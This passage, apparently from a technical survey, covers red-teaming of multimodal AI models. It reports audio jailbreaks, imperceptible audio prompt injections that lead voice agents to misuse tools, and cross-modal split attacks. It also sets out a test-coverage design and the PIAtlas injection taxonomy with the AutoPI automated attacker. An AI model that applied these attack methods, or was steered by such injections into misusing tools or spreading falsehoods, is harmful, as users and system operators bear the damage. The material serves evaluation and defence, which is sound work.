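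No single change of voice works on every model. Peng and colleagues found average attack success rates between 22.1% and 24.5% for British, Indian and Australian accents, close to the rate for the default American voice. But all three accents raised Spirit LM's rate from 27.2% to about 40%, and a British accent halved SALMONN's, from 38.6% to 19.1%. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports that no single emotion was the most dangerous for every model, though for Gemini 2.0 Flash the spread between emotions was about as large as the average unsafe rate. In *Now You Hear Me* (2026), controlling the style of delivery raised an existing attack's success rate on GPT-4o Realtime from 87.00% to 96.33%.

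Studies disagree on whether attacks work better in English or in other languages. Savoldi and colleagues found clearly unsafe answers to 5.1% of English requests and 10.0% of requests in the other four languages. Voxtral's rate was 28% in Spanish and French, 15 points higher than in English. Peng and colleagues, who used machine translations and mostly older models, found that attacks succeeded less often outside English, and suspect that the models had too little training data in other languages. Both results make sense if a model has to understand a language before it can do harm in it, but I would not assume either pattern for an untested model.

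Even a recording without speech can make a model's answers less safe. Savoldi and colleagues typed the harmful request in full and attached six seconds of silence, background noise or babble. Most of the open models gave more unsafe or borderline answers than they gave to the same text alone, by up to 20 points for Voxtral.

### Signals that carry no intelligible instruction

An attacker can change a sound so that a model reacts to something a listener doesn't notice, as with altered pixels in images. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can tamper with a recording but can't see or change what the user asks about it. The altered recordings sounded like ordinary speech, music or noise with some room echo. Across 13 models, the attack's average success rate ranged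 from 79% to 96% depending on the kind of misbehaviour, which included refusing the user's request, passing on false information and misusing tools. SpeechGPT was the exception, with success rates of 15% to 42%.

The same recordings worked on commercial voice agents, causing tool misuse in 58% of attempts on a Microsoft Azure agent and 65% on one from Mistral. Both are hosted agents related to models whose internals are public, and Chen, Wang and colleagues had selected recordings that already worked on those public models. On a larger Mistral model with the same audio encoder but a different language model, the rate was 41%. Warning the model about injected instructions reduced success by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking it to check its own reply caught 28% of the attacks.

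In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used altered recordings of harmless speech, such as questions about the weather, to get harmful answers. They report average success rates of 60% to 78% across two benchmarks and five models. Such attacks don't always carry over to closed models. In *AudioJailbreak* (2025), attacks prepared on eight open models all failed on GPT-4o-Audio.

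*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) considers an attack that plays a sound over a user's live speech. A synthetic voice reading out the instruction is a poor substitute, because people nearby would hear it and it works badly in noisy surroundings.

An attack's label can be misleading. *JALMBench* lists AdvWave, the attack with its highest rate (96.2%), as "audio-originated". In the version tested, however, another model rewrites the text of the request for up to 30 rounds before a synthetic voice reads it. The result is therefore at least as much evidence about text attacks as about audio attacks.

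### Dialogue, and who is speaking

Some attacks split a harmful request between two speakers in a recorded conversation, so that neither speaker says all of it. The next table shows the results for one such attack.

A conversation can also be unsafe because of who is in it or where it takes place. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) tests whether a model changes its answer when the risk lies in the sound rather than the words. *ParaBridge* (2026) lists VoxSafeBench's cases, which include a child's voice, a speaker with impaired capacity, a child in the background and unsafe surroundings. Safeguards that looked strong in text often weakened in these cases. The models had usually picked up the cue but answered as if it weren't there. This kind of failure can happen without an attacker, and a text suite can't find it because typed requests leave out the sound.

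### The argument for testing only in text

Text tests can replace audio tests only if three conditions hold. Speech and text with the same meaning must put the model in nearly the same internal state, similar states must produce similar outputs, and every effective audio attack must have a text counterpart. If all three hold, a text suite subsumes the audio tests.

*The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best support for this argument, though it makes a different point. "Alignment" in the title means the match between a model's internal representations of speech and text. Developers work to improve that match, and the "curse" is that jailbreaks found in text then carry over to speech.

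Let P_audio and P_text be the distributions of internal states that spoken and typed versions of the same prompts produce. Their difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. In words, if the divergence is under δ, the probabilities of an unsafe output from speech and from text differ by at most the square root of δ/2. In symbols,

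if KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) < δ, then |Pr_audio(unsafe) − Pr_text(unsafe)| ≤ √(δ/2).

To prove this, let f(z) be the chance that the model gives an unsafe output from state z. Because f(z) is between 0 and 1, its averages under the two distributions differ by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by √(KL/2).

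For δ = 0.02, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If typed attacks succeed 84% of the time, spoken versions must succeed between 74% and 94% of the time. At δ = 2, the limit reaches 100 points, so any success rate for spoken attacks is consistent with the theorem.

### What the experiment found

Chen, Yu and colleagues tested five models on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 misuse requests in ten categories. They used three text attacks, PAP (which uses persuasion), AutoDAN-Turbo (which builds a library of strategies) and ReNeLLM (which hides the request inside another task, such as editing code). They ran each attack as text and again through a text-to-speech program, and compared the results with those of four attacks designed for audio. The table gives the average score, from 0 to 1, for how specifically and convincingly the reply complied.

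| Attack | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen3-Omni | InteractiveOmni | GPT-4o-audio | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, typed | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Plain request, spoken | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| PAP, typed | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| PAP, spoken | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, typed | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
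| AutoDAN-Turbo, spoken | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| ReNeLLM, typed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| ReNeLLM, spoken | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Audio: harmful word spelled out | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Audio: recorded dialogue | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Audio: spoken story | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
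| Audio: edited speech | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Spoken PAP had the highest average of any audio attack, and on four of the five models it beat all four attacks designed for audio. On the fifth, InteractiveOmni, the dialogue attack scored 0.69 and the best converted text attack scored 0.35, so a team that used only converted attacks would have badly underestimated the danger.

Chen, Yu and colleagues also took prompts that had worked on Qwen3-Omni and played them to the other four models, as an attacker with only microphone access would have to. Spoken PAP averaged 0.71, the spoken story 0.27 and edited speech 0.21.

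These comparisons somewhat favour the converted attacks. PAP could try up to 25 prompts per request, while the spoken story had three templates and edited speech had ten variants. In the microphone test, the converted prompts had already succeeded on one model, whereas the two audio attacks were tried on every request. The study also left out signal-level attacks that need access to a model's internals, such as those of Chen, Wang and colleagues. It therefore shows that converted text attacks are strong, but doesn't establish that they are the strongest possible audio attacks.

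Chen, Yu and colleagues also estimated the divergence for two of the models. The next table lists their estimates alongside the theorem's limit and the gap in the scores above. The same proof covers an average score because it only requires a quantity between 0 and 1.

| Model and attack | Estimated divergence | Largest gap allowed | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
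| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM | 3.33 | no limit | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni, PAP | 3.40 | no limit | 0.48 |
| InteractiveOmni, AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | no limit | 0.61 |
| InteractiveOmni, ReNeLLM | 3.37 | no limit | 0.47 |

The two cases with a limit fall within it, but the divergence is only a rough guide to the size of the gap. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM lost almost the same amount of effectiveness in speech, although one divergence was fifteen times the other.

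### Same meaning, different state

Four of those six divergences are above 2, so the first requirement fails for one attack on one model and for all three attacks on the other. ReNeLLM's prompts depend on brackets, line breaks and other formatting that a synthetic voice drops or reads out as words. InteractiveOmni seems to represent speech and text differently whatever the prompt.

The theorem also implies that if the two rates differ by g, the divergence is at least 2g². LLaMA-Omni's 49-point gap in *JALMBench* therefore implies a divergence of at least 0.49 for plain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

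Text tests can also overstate the risk from audio. *Render Before Reading* (2026) presented instructions planted in untrusted content as speech instead of text, while leaving the trusted instructions typed. The attack's success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.3% on GPT-Audio mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% on Qwen3.5 Omni plus. Results may differ for a voice assistant that also takes its trusted instructions by speech.

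### Similar states, similar outputs

This step is a theorem, so it can fail only if a team misapplies it. But a limit of 10 points is loose for a serious failure. If typed attacks never get the office assistant to pay a false invoice, spoken ones could still succeed up to 10% of the time with δ = 0.02. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one point would require a divergence of at most 0.0002.

The limit also applies only to averages over a whole set of prompts. Text and audio attacks can have similar average success rates but succeed on different prompts, as typed and pictured requests can, so a team that wants to know which invoice attacks work when spoken still has to test them as audio.

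To estimate δ, Chen, Yu and colleagues reduced each internal state to 15 numbers and trained a classifier to tell speech from text. This compression can only shrink the divergence, so the true value may be larger than 0.02. Estimating δ also requires access to the model's internals and running the spoken prompts, by which point the team could have recorded whether the spoken attacks worked.

Finally, the theorem uses one definition of "unsafe" for both modalities, but in *VoxSafeBench*, an answer that is fine for an adult who types may be unsafe for a child who speaks. A model that gives both users the same answer satisfies the theorem perfectly, even when that answer is unsafe for the child.

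### Audio attacks without a text counterpart

The argument fails most clearly when an attacker alters the sound of a recording but not its words. An altered recording of a question about the weather still has the same transcript, so typing the question does not test the attack, and no other typed prompt reproduces the altered sound. The attack works by putting the model in a state that the words alone would not produce, so a small divergence measured on ordinary speech gives no protection against it. Chen, Yu and colleagues show that safe behaviour in text should carry over to speech when the divergence is small, but they acknowledge that their analysis does not account for signal-level changes that break the match.

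A team has good reason to test controls on the harmful action with text first. An attacker can also use a typed injection to tell the office assistant to email a file, and if the software asks the user to confirm every email, it will do so wherever the instruction came from. But text tests don't show whether a recording can trigger the action, or whether a filter that looks for suspicious words will find any in the recording.

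So a text suite converted to speech is the minimum for any model that accepts speech, and a new audio attack should count as an advance only if it beats that suite. A campaign also needs separate items for changed voices, background sound and altered signals. For the office assistant, these three categories plus plain speech, at each of three entry points, make 12 items, and the converted text suite covers the three for plain speech.

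The altered-signal items are the hardest to cover, for the same reason that altered images are. An outside team that has neither access to the model's internals nor a similar public model should report these items as untested rather than passed.

### When the system transcribes first

The extreme case of the theorem is a system that converts speech to text before passing it to the language model. Chen, Yu and colleagues treat this as δ = 0, because the model receives only text. A text suite then tests the language model properly, but not the speech recogniser. Recognisers make mistakes, and an altered recording can cause one to output words that nobody said. The team still has to check which recordings produce a dangerous transcript.

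A model with an audio encoder can behave much like a text model that reads a transcript. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared speech models with pipelines that joined the Whisper recogniser to the same underlying language model. On sorting news stories by topic, Ultravox and its matching pipeline agreed almost perfectly (0.93 on Cohen's κ, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its pipeline (κ between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks that depend only on the words).

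The tasks were harmless, and the similarity did not extend to attacks. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested another version of Ultravox with altered recordings, which got it to misuse tools in 86% to 100% of trials. A model can act like a transcriber on ordinary speech and still react to a signal that a transcript would not capture.

Noise also affects speech models and transcription pipelines differently, and neither design always handles it better. Billa found that with background babble as loud as the speaker, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 points of accuracy at judging sentiment, while a Whisper pipeline lost 2.6. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026), a speech model beat a comparable pipeline at every noise level. A team should therefore run noise tests on the product it is checking. For the same reason, it should keep the product's other parts in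 place, as OpenAI did when it evaluated its 2026 voice model GPT-Live-1 together with the models that GPT-Live-1 delegates complex work to.

Transcription also removes information that a safe answer may need. The words "how do I open this bottle?" look the same whether an adult or a small child asks, and the transcript usually leaves out slurred speech, fear in the voice and a bystander talking nearby. A language model that receives only the transcript can't use these missing cues.

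The same loss can affect the judge. Savoldi and colleagues gave their judge transcripts because models that judge audio directly still perform worse. That was reasonable for requests with harmful wording, but when the harm depends on a child's voice or an altered recording, the judge would need the audio, or at least a note of what the recording contained.

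## Attacks split across modalities and the coverage of combinations

A red team that tests typed text, images and audio separately can miss an attack whose meaning is split across them. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a video of police on patrol sent with a typed question about how to overcome obstacles. Neither part is harmful alone, but together they suggest a criminal purpose.

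### When an attack is cross-modal

An attack is cross-modal in the strict sense if its effect depends on the combination of two or more modalities. Each part looks harmless and would not work alone. FigStep does not meet this definition, because transcribing the text in its image recovers the whole request. A jailbreak read aloud doesn't meet it either.

A team can check a split attack by examining each part separately. For *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025), three annotators judged each pair of image and text, and a pair stayed in the unsafe set only if the majority found the image safe alone, the text safe alone, and the text unsafe given the image. This checks whether each part is harmful alone, but the team also has to send each part to the model by itself to check whether it is effective alone.

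The distinction matters because many filters inspect each input separately. Such a filter may catch FigStep if it can read images, but it can't detect a strictly cross-modal attack, which pairs inputs that are each harmless on their own. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark of such pairs, and ran its inputs through the safety filters of two commercial services, which rated about 95% of the inputs as safe.

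### Safe parts, unsafe together

SIUO's main set has 167 handwritten cases in nine areas, including self-harm, crime and privacy. The best of 15 models, GPT-4V, answered safely 53% of the time, and 13 models scored below 50%. Many of the cases are questions that a user in a dangerous situation might ask sincerely, rather than attacks, but an attacker can exploit the same weakness by moving the revealing detail out of the text.

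Newer models still have this weakness. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested four open models on HoliSafe, a benchmark that sorts requests by whether the text and the image are each safe alone. The table gives attack success rates for the models with no added defence.

| Model | Safe text, safe image | Safe text, unsafe image | Unsafe text, safe image | Both unsafe |
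|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.7% | 92.5% | 33.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 82.2% | 96.7% | 52.2% | 41.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 79.5% | 92.2% | 52.7% | 40.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 91.1% | 99.8% | 79.6% | 75.7% |

Only the first column is strictly cross-modal. All four models did much better when the text was openly harmful, which suggests that their safety training depends heavily on wording. They did worst when the harm was plainly visible in the image and the text was innocent, so strictly cross-modal requests were not the most dangerous kind here.

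Xiao and colleagues also read 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failed answers. In 37% of them, the model seemed to overlook the risky part of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the risky content but raised no concern, so better image recognition alone would not fix most of these failures.

In *MCBench*, Luong, Vu and colleagues (2026) split the evidence among an image, a sound clip and a written remark. They wrote each unsafe scenario as a rule ("if this and this, then unsafe") and changed one or two conditions to make a safe twin. The best models classified about 64% of scenarios correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The models often classified a safe scenario as unsafe because of one worrying detail, an error that would go undetected without the safe twins. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, recognised only 33% of the safe scenarios about illegal acts as safe.

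### Checking that a test needs both parts

Some tests that look cross-modal can be passed using only one modality. *VLSBench* (2024) reports that training on text alone was enough for models to pass popular image-and-text safety benchmarks, because the typed question already revealed the harm.

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audited six newer benchmarks and found related problems. With the images removed, one model still ranked a random unsafe HoliSafe case above a random safe one 91% of the time, and seven of 14 models ranked the cases better without the images than with them. The HoliSafe rates above may therefore be a weaker measure of joint understanding than their column headings imply. In the chat part of MSSBench, which pairs each request with a safe and a dangerous scene, the unsafe photographs tended to be larger. A rule based only on image size labelled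 82.3% of cases correctly, and only one of seven commercial models clearly beat it. On a corrected subset of 88 pairs, the rule did no better than chance.

A team that borrows a cross-modal benchmark should therefore run it with each modality removed before counting its items as covered.

### Adding modalities and splitting a request

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a request arrives through more modalities at once. (OmniSafeBench-MM, an image benchmark, is a separate project.) The study put each of 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, from plain text to video with noisy speech and typed instructions, which gave 23,328 tests. It evaluated eleven models. A separate harmless question checked whether the model had understood each input, and the attack success rate counts only the inputs it understood. The table shows seven of the models.

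| Model | One modality | Two modalities | Three modalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | 25.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% |

A combined score that also rewards refusals fell for all eleven models at each step. For seven models, the most dangerous form of attack used three modalities. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on typed text with noisy speech, where 50.8% of attacks succeeded, so testing only the inputs with the most modalities would have missed its worst result.

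In most of these tests, the picture, the speech and the text all repeat the same harmful content, so the tests are not cross-modal in the strict sense. They show that safety training carries over poorly to richer inputs, but not whether a model can put together content that is split across modalities.

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gathered 183,977 inputs from 37 sources, including Omni-SafetyBench, and tested how well 15 systems flagged the unsafe ones. Seven were general models and eight were guardrails, which are models built to screen inputs. On average, the systems caught 86% of unsafe inputs in text alone, 89% in images alone, 90% in audio alone and 42% in video alone. They caught 83% for text with an image, 87% for text with audio and 89% for all three together, so combining text, images and audio barely affected detection. However, they caught an average of only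 39% of SIUO's pairs, in which the text and the image are each safe on their own.

A filter has several chances to detect harm that is repeated across modalities, but it cannot detect split harm from any single part. A campaign's list of coverage items should therefore record whether each multimodal test repeats or splits the harm.

A high catch rate on split inputs can also mislead. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged 69% of the SIUO pairs, but it flagged 99% of a set of image queries after Wang and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones.

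### Covering pairs instead of everything

An attack might work only when it combines a particular modality, entry point and target, such as audio sent by email against one tool, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Combinatorial testing limits the work. Testers describe each test by its factors, such as modality and entry point, and choose one value for each. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as the share of valid combinations of values of any t factors that appear in at least one test. A covering array is a set of tests that includes every such combination. Three-way coverage subsumes two-way coverage, since every triple contains its pairs.

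The office assistant example has five factors: three modalities, three entry points, three conversation forms, the four action tools and six classes of attack technique, labelled A to F. These give 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 6 = 648 full combinations. There are 141 pairs of values to cover, found by multiplying the number of values in each of the ten pairs of factors and adding the products.

Each test covers ten pairs, but only one of them matches a technique with a tool. There are 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs, so the team needs at least 24 tests. The plan below covers every pair in 24 tests. Each cell is one test and gives its modality, entry point and conversation form.

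| Technique | Send email | Pay invoice | Share file | Write to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | text, chat, one turn | image, web, several turns | audio, email, carried over | text, chat, one turn |
| B | image, email, one turn | audio, chat, several turns | text, web, carried over | image, email, one turn |
| C | audio, web, one turn | text, email, several turns | image, chat, carried over | audio, web, one turn |
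| D | text, chat, several turns | image, web, carried over | audio, email, one turn | text, chat, several turns |
| E | image, email, carried over | audio, chat, one turn | text, web, several turns | image, email, carried over |
| F | audio, web, one turn | text, email, several turns | image, chat, carried over | audio, web, one turn |

The plan tests images sent by email, images against the invoice tool, and email against the invoice tool, but it never sends an image by email to get an invoice paid. It therefore can't find an attack that needs all three, even though it covers every pair. Covering all 513 triples takes at least 72 tests, because technique, tool and any three-valued factor have 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations.

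The factors also leave out cross-modal attacks, since each of the 648 combinations has exactly one modality. The team can fix this by giving the modality factor seven values: the three single modalities, the three pairs and all three together. That raises the number of full combinations to 1,512, the number of pairs of values to 205 and the minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair to 42. Covering attacks split between entry points, such as an image in an email and a question in the chat, would need a similar change to the entry point factor.

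### Impossible combinations and random outcomes

Some combinations cannot occur, and the team should leave them out of the total instead of counting them as missed. For example, if the assistant reads web pages but never plays their audio, one pair and 72 of the 648 full combinations are impossible.

Four tests in the plan put audio on a web page. Deleting them would remove the only test of technique C against the email tool, but the team can revise them and keep all 24 tests. For technique C, it sends the audio by email in the first test and puts text on the web page in the last. For technique F, it puts text on the web page in the first test and sends the audio by email in the last. The revised plan covers all 140 remaining pairs. ACTS and PICT, which *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists among the available tools, generate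 covering arrays automatically.

A combination that a safeguard blocks is different from one that cannot occur. If the assistant can play web audio but a filter is supposed to stop it, the team has to test the filter.

One test per cell is also weak evidence when outcomes are random. Repeating each test 60 times would make the team fairly sure of seeing a weakness like the 5% one in the invoice tool, but it would turn the plan's 24 tests into 1,440 runs. The right number of repeats depends on how rare a failure the team wants to detect.

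### Whether a few factors are enough

The case for covering arrays rests on a finding by Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that most failures in ordinary software depend on only a few interacting factors. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), citing studies of real systems, says that testing combinations of two to four inputs can find more than 90% of failures. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) explains that if no failure needs more than t factors, covering all t-way combinations is effectively as good as testing everything. This holds only if a combination that can cause a failure always does, which is often untrue of a model.

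Nobody appears to have measured how many factors successful attacks on AI models depend on. *TestifAI* (2026) describes the few-factor rule as an assumption. It also notes that earlier uses in deep learning aimed for varied tests but did not model how combinations affect a model's behaviour.

The closest evidence comes from tests of harmless distortions. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four open models 1,500 questions about pictures. They distorted the pictures in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. This gives 20 versions of each picture and 20 of each question, or 400 joint tests per question. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when only the picture was slightly blurred or only the question was slightly garbled, but answered "brown" when both were distorted.

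Among questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly in all 40 single-distortion tests, 26–29% failed at least one test that combined distortions. Fewer than 0.6% of these joint tests failed, so the average failure rate made the problem look small. Among questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11–14% failed at least one other joint test.

Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 joint tests per question. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions each method found.

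| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for all pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest distortions first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that had broken other models | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did better than random choice but worse than a very simple rule. With 25 tests, an array includes each pairing of a picture distortion and a question distortion only once, at one of 16 combinations of strength, but many failures occurred only at particular strengths. The failures depended on all four factors together, so pair coverage was a poor fit.

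These results are not conclusive for red teams because the models had at most 8 billion parameters and nobody was attacking them. They do suggest using a covering array as a minimum and using the remaining effort to test combinations that have already worked against other models.

### Who chooses the factors

Pair coverage accounts only for the factors the tester chooses. The office assistant's plan doesn't include language as a factor, so a team could run all 24 tests in English and truthfully report 100% pair coverage, even though the speech model Voxtral gave clearly unsafe answers much more often in Spanish and French than in English.

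How testers divide the factors also changes what "all pairs" means. In Wan and Wang's experiment, full pair coverage requires all 400 tests if the picture version and the question version are treated as two factors with 20 values each. If the type and strength of each distortion are treated as separate factors, a tester could report the same 100% coverage with as few as 25 tests.

The best reply is that the team can publish its list of factors so that others can challenge it. Anyone who reads the assistant's five factors can point out that language is missing. Adding it as a sixth factor, with five languages, would raise the number of pairs from 141 to 236 but the minimum number of tests only from 24 to 30. Publishing the list doesn't help with a factor that nobody has thought of, but without the list, a reader who sees an attack success rate couldn't tell that every test was in English.

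## Coverage of attack techniques

The office assistant's test plan had six classes of attack technique, labelled A to F, but did not define them. A team needs a list of specific techniques before it can claim to have covered them, and an attack success rate does not measure that coverage. Suppose one team breaks 60 of 100 scenarios with a single technique, while another breaks 40 using that technique and nine others. The first team reports the higher success rate but did not test the other nine techniques.

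Red-teaming results that cover few kinds of attack also do harm later, because developers train new models on the attacks that worked. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an experiment in which the success rate of one family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after developers added different attacks, clustered around two templates, to a model's training.

Technique coverage is the share of a list of attack techniques that a campaign has covered. Two teams can compare their scores only if they use the same list, so the list has to be public.

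### Six ways to build an injection

PIAtlas, a taxonomy from October 2026 (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026, *SoK*), sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. It is based on six decisions a model makes about text: reading the words, attributing them to a source, recognising an instruction and ranking it against others, weighing the reasons to comply, judging the request within a situation, and choosing a form for the reply. These decisions are a simplified description of the model's behaviour, not its internals. An attacker can interfere with each decision by changing one part of the text without changing the request, and each part defines one class. The six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

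Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to classify 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. On a sample of 300 templates, the model's labels closely matched those of one of the researchers. The table gives the share of templates in each class, and a template can belong to several classes.

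| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | the instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | where the text seems to come from | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | how easily a filter can read the text | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | the reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | the role or situation | 14% | 4% |
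| Output coercion | the form of the reply | 8% | 12% |

The benchmarks researchers commonly use to evaluate agent defences are even narrower. AgentDojo and AgentDyn cover four classes each, InjecAgent and ASB cover only two, and none of the four contains scenario framing. These counts are generous, because a class counts as covered if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it. AgentDyn, for example, counts as covering obfuscation because one of its eleven templates uses it.

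The competition column shows the techniques people tried against a live defence, whether or not they worked. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions from LLMail-Inject and a second competition achieved their aim. The column also covers just one competition with one kind of assistant, so the 69% for obfuscation may not hold elsewhere. Still, a developer cannot use a benchmark with almost no obfuscation to check whether a defence stops obfuscated attacks.

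### What the taxonomy leaves out

By design, PIAtlas does not classify attacks by the attacker's goal, how the attack was found, or how it was delivered, including its modality, entry point and number of turns. It classifies an instruction in a picture by its words, as if the attacker had typed them. It does not cover altered images and sounds that carry no readable instruction. A team could therefore cover all 34 techniques in typed text without testing an image or a recording, so technique coverage and modality coverage are incomparable.

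How an attack is delivered often determines whether it works. Damianakis and Psounis analysed thirteen publicly disclosed incidents and found that many used plain wording and relied on the method of delivery. They also cite Anthropic's account of training a model to recognise injections in tool results. Early versions of the model became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that the user had pasted. The number of turns also matters. *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report by Conley and Chang (2026), found that adding multi-turn tests to single-turn tests changed the ranking of closed models.

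Technique therefore belongs in the test plan as one factor among several. If A to F stand for the six PIAtlas classes, the office assistant's plan still needs 24 tests to cover every pair. If the team lists the 34 techniques instead, the plan needs at least 34 × 4 = 136 tests, because each technique must be tested with each of the four action tools. Technique coverage subsumes class coverage, but here it requires more than five times as many tests.

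### The worst-case argument

An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a system is only as strong as its resistance to the class it handles worst. AutoPI, an automated attacker that Damianakis and Psounis released in November 2026, rests on this argument. Let R_c(f) be the share of scenarios in which system f withstands the best attacker restricted to class c. If C is the set of all classes and S is the set a team has tested, then

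min over S of R_c(f) ≥ min over C of R_c(f).

Adding a class to the right-hand side can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so omitting one either makes the system look more robust or makes no difference. Suppose the office assistant withstands scenario framing in 50% of scenarios and each of the other classes in at least 80%. A team that borrows AgentDojo's templates will miss the 50% result and find a minimum of at least 80%.

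Even the true minimum can overstate robustness, because an attacker can choose a different class for each scenario. If structural spoofing breaks half the scenarios and social engineering breaks the other half, the assistant withstands each class in 50% of scenarios but both classes in none. A team should also report the share of scenarios in which the assistant withstood every class.

Damianakis and Psounis illustrate the size of the gap with figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They report that Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts, but resisted an attacker restricted to turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, in only 36% of the same scenarios.

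A general attacker can also use turn injection, so the best possible general attacker would do at least as well as a restricted one. The general attacker in the example broke 40% of the scenarios, while the restricted attacker broke 64%, so the general attacker had not searched structural spoofing thoroughly. A list of attack classes would not have exposed this gap if the team had ticked off structural spoofing after a few weak attempts.

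### What AutoPI measured

For each scenario, AutoPI works through the taxonomy until an attack succeeds. It starts with the benchmark's ready-made attack, if there is one. A language model then writes an injection for each of 132 sub-techniques (the published 131 plus one added for a technique that had none) and up to three variants of each injection that fails. A judge model describes why each attempt failed. The maximum is 1 + 132 + 396 = 529 attempts per scenario.

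Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI on AgentDojo, whose simulated agents handle banking, travel, chat and office tasks. They mainly attacked Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, in 949 scenarios. They compared AutoPI with three other attackers that adapt to their target. PIMiner draws on a library of strategies, Climbing the Hill trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo uses a language model to improve its attacks. A technique counts as covered if it appears in at least one successful attack.

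| Attacker | Techniques covered (of 34) | Sub-techniques covered (of 132) | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's ready-made attack | 5 (15%) | 5 (4%) | 10.4% |
| PIMiner | 22 (65%) | 48 (36%) | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 (62%) | 38 (29%) | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | 21 (62%) | 38 (29%) | 62.2%, without the hardest tasks |
| AutoPI, one pass through the taxonomy | 26 (76%) | 54 (41%) | 24.4% |
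| AutoPI, one pass plus variants | 31 (91%) | 78 (59%) | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, variants of the ready-made attack only | 20 (59%) | 35 (27%) | 68.2% |

Climbing the Hill broke more than three times as many scenarios as a single AutoPI pass but covered five fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. AutoPI's two full strategies show the same trade-off. Refining a strong attack broke more scenarios than trying everything on the list, but covered fewer techniques.

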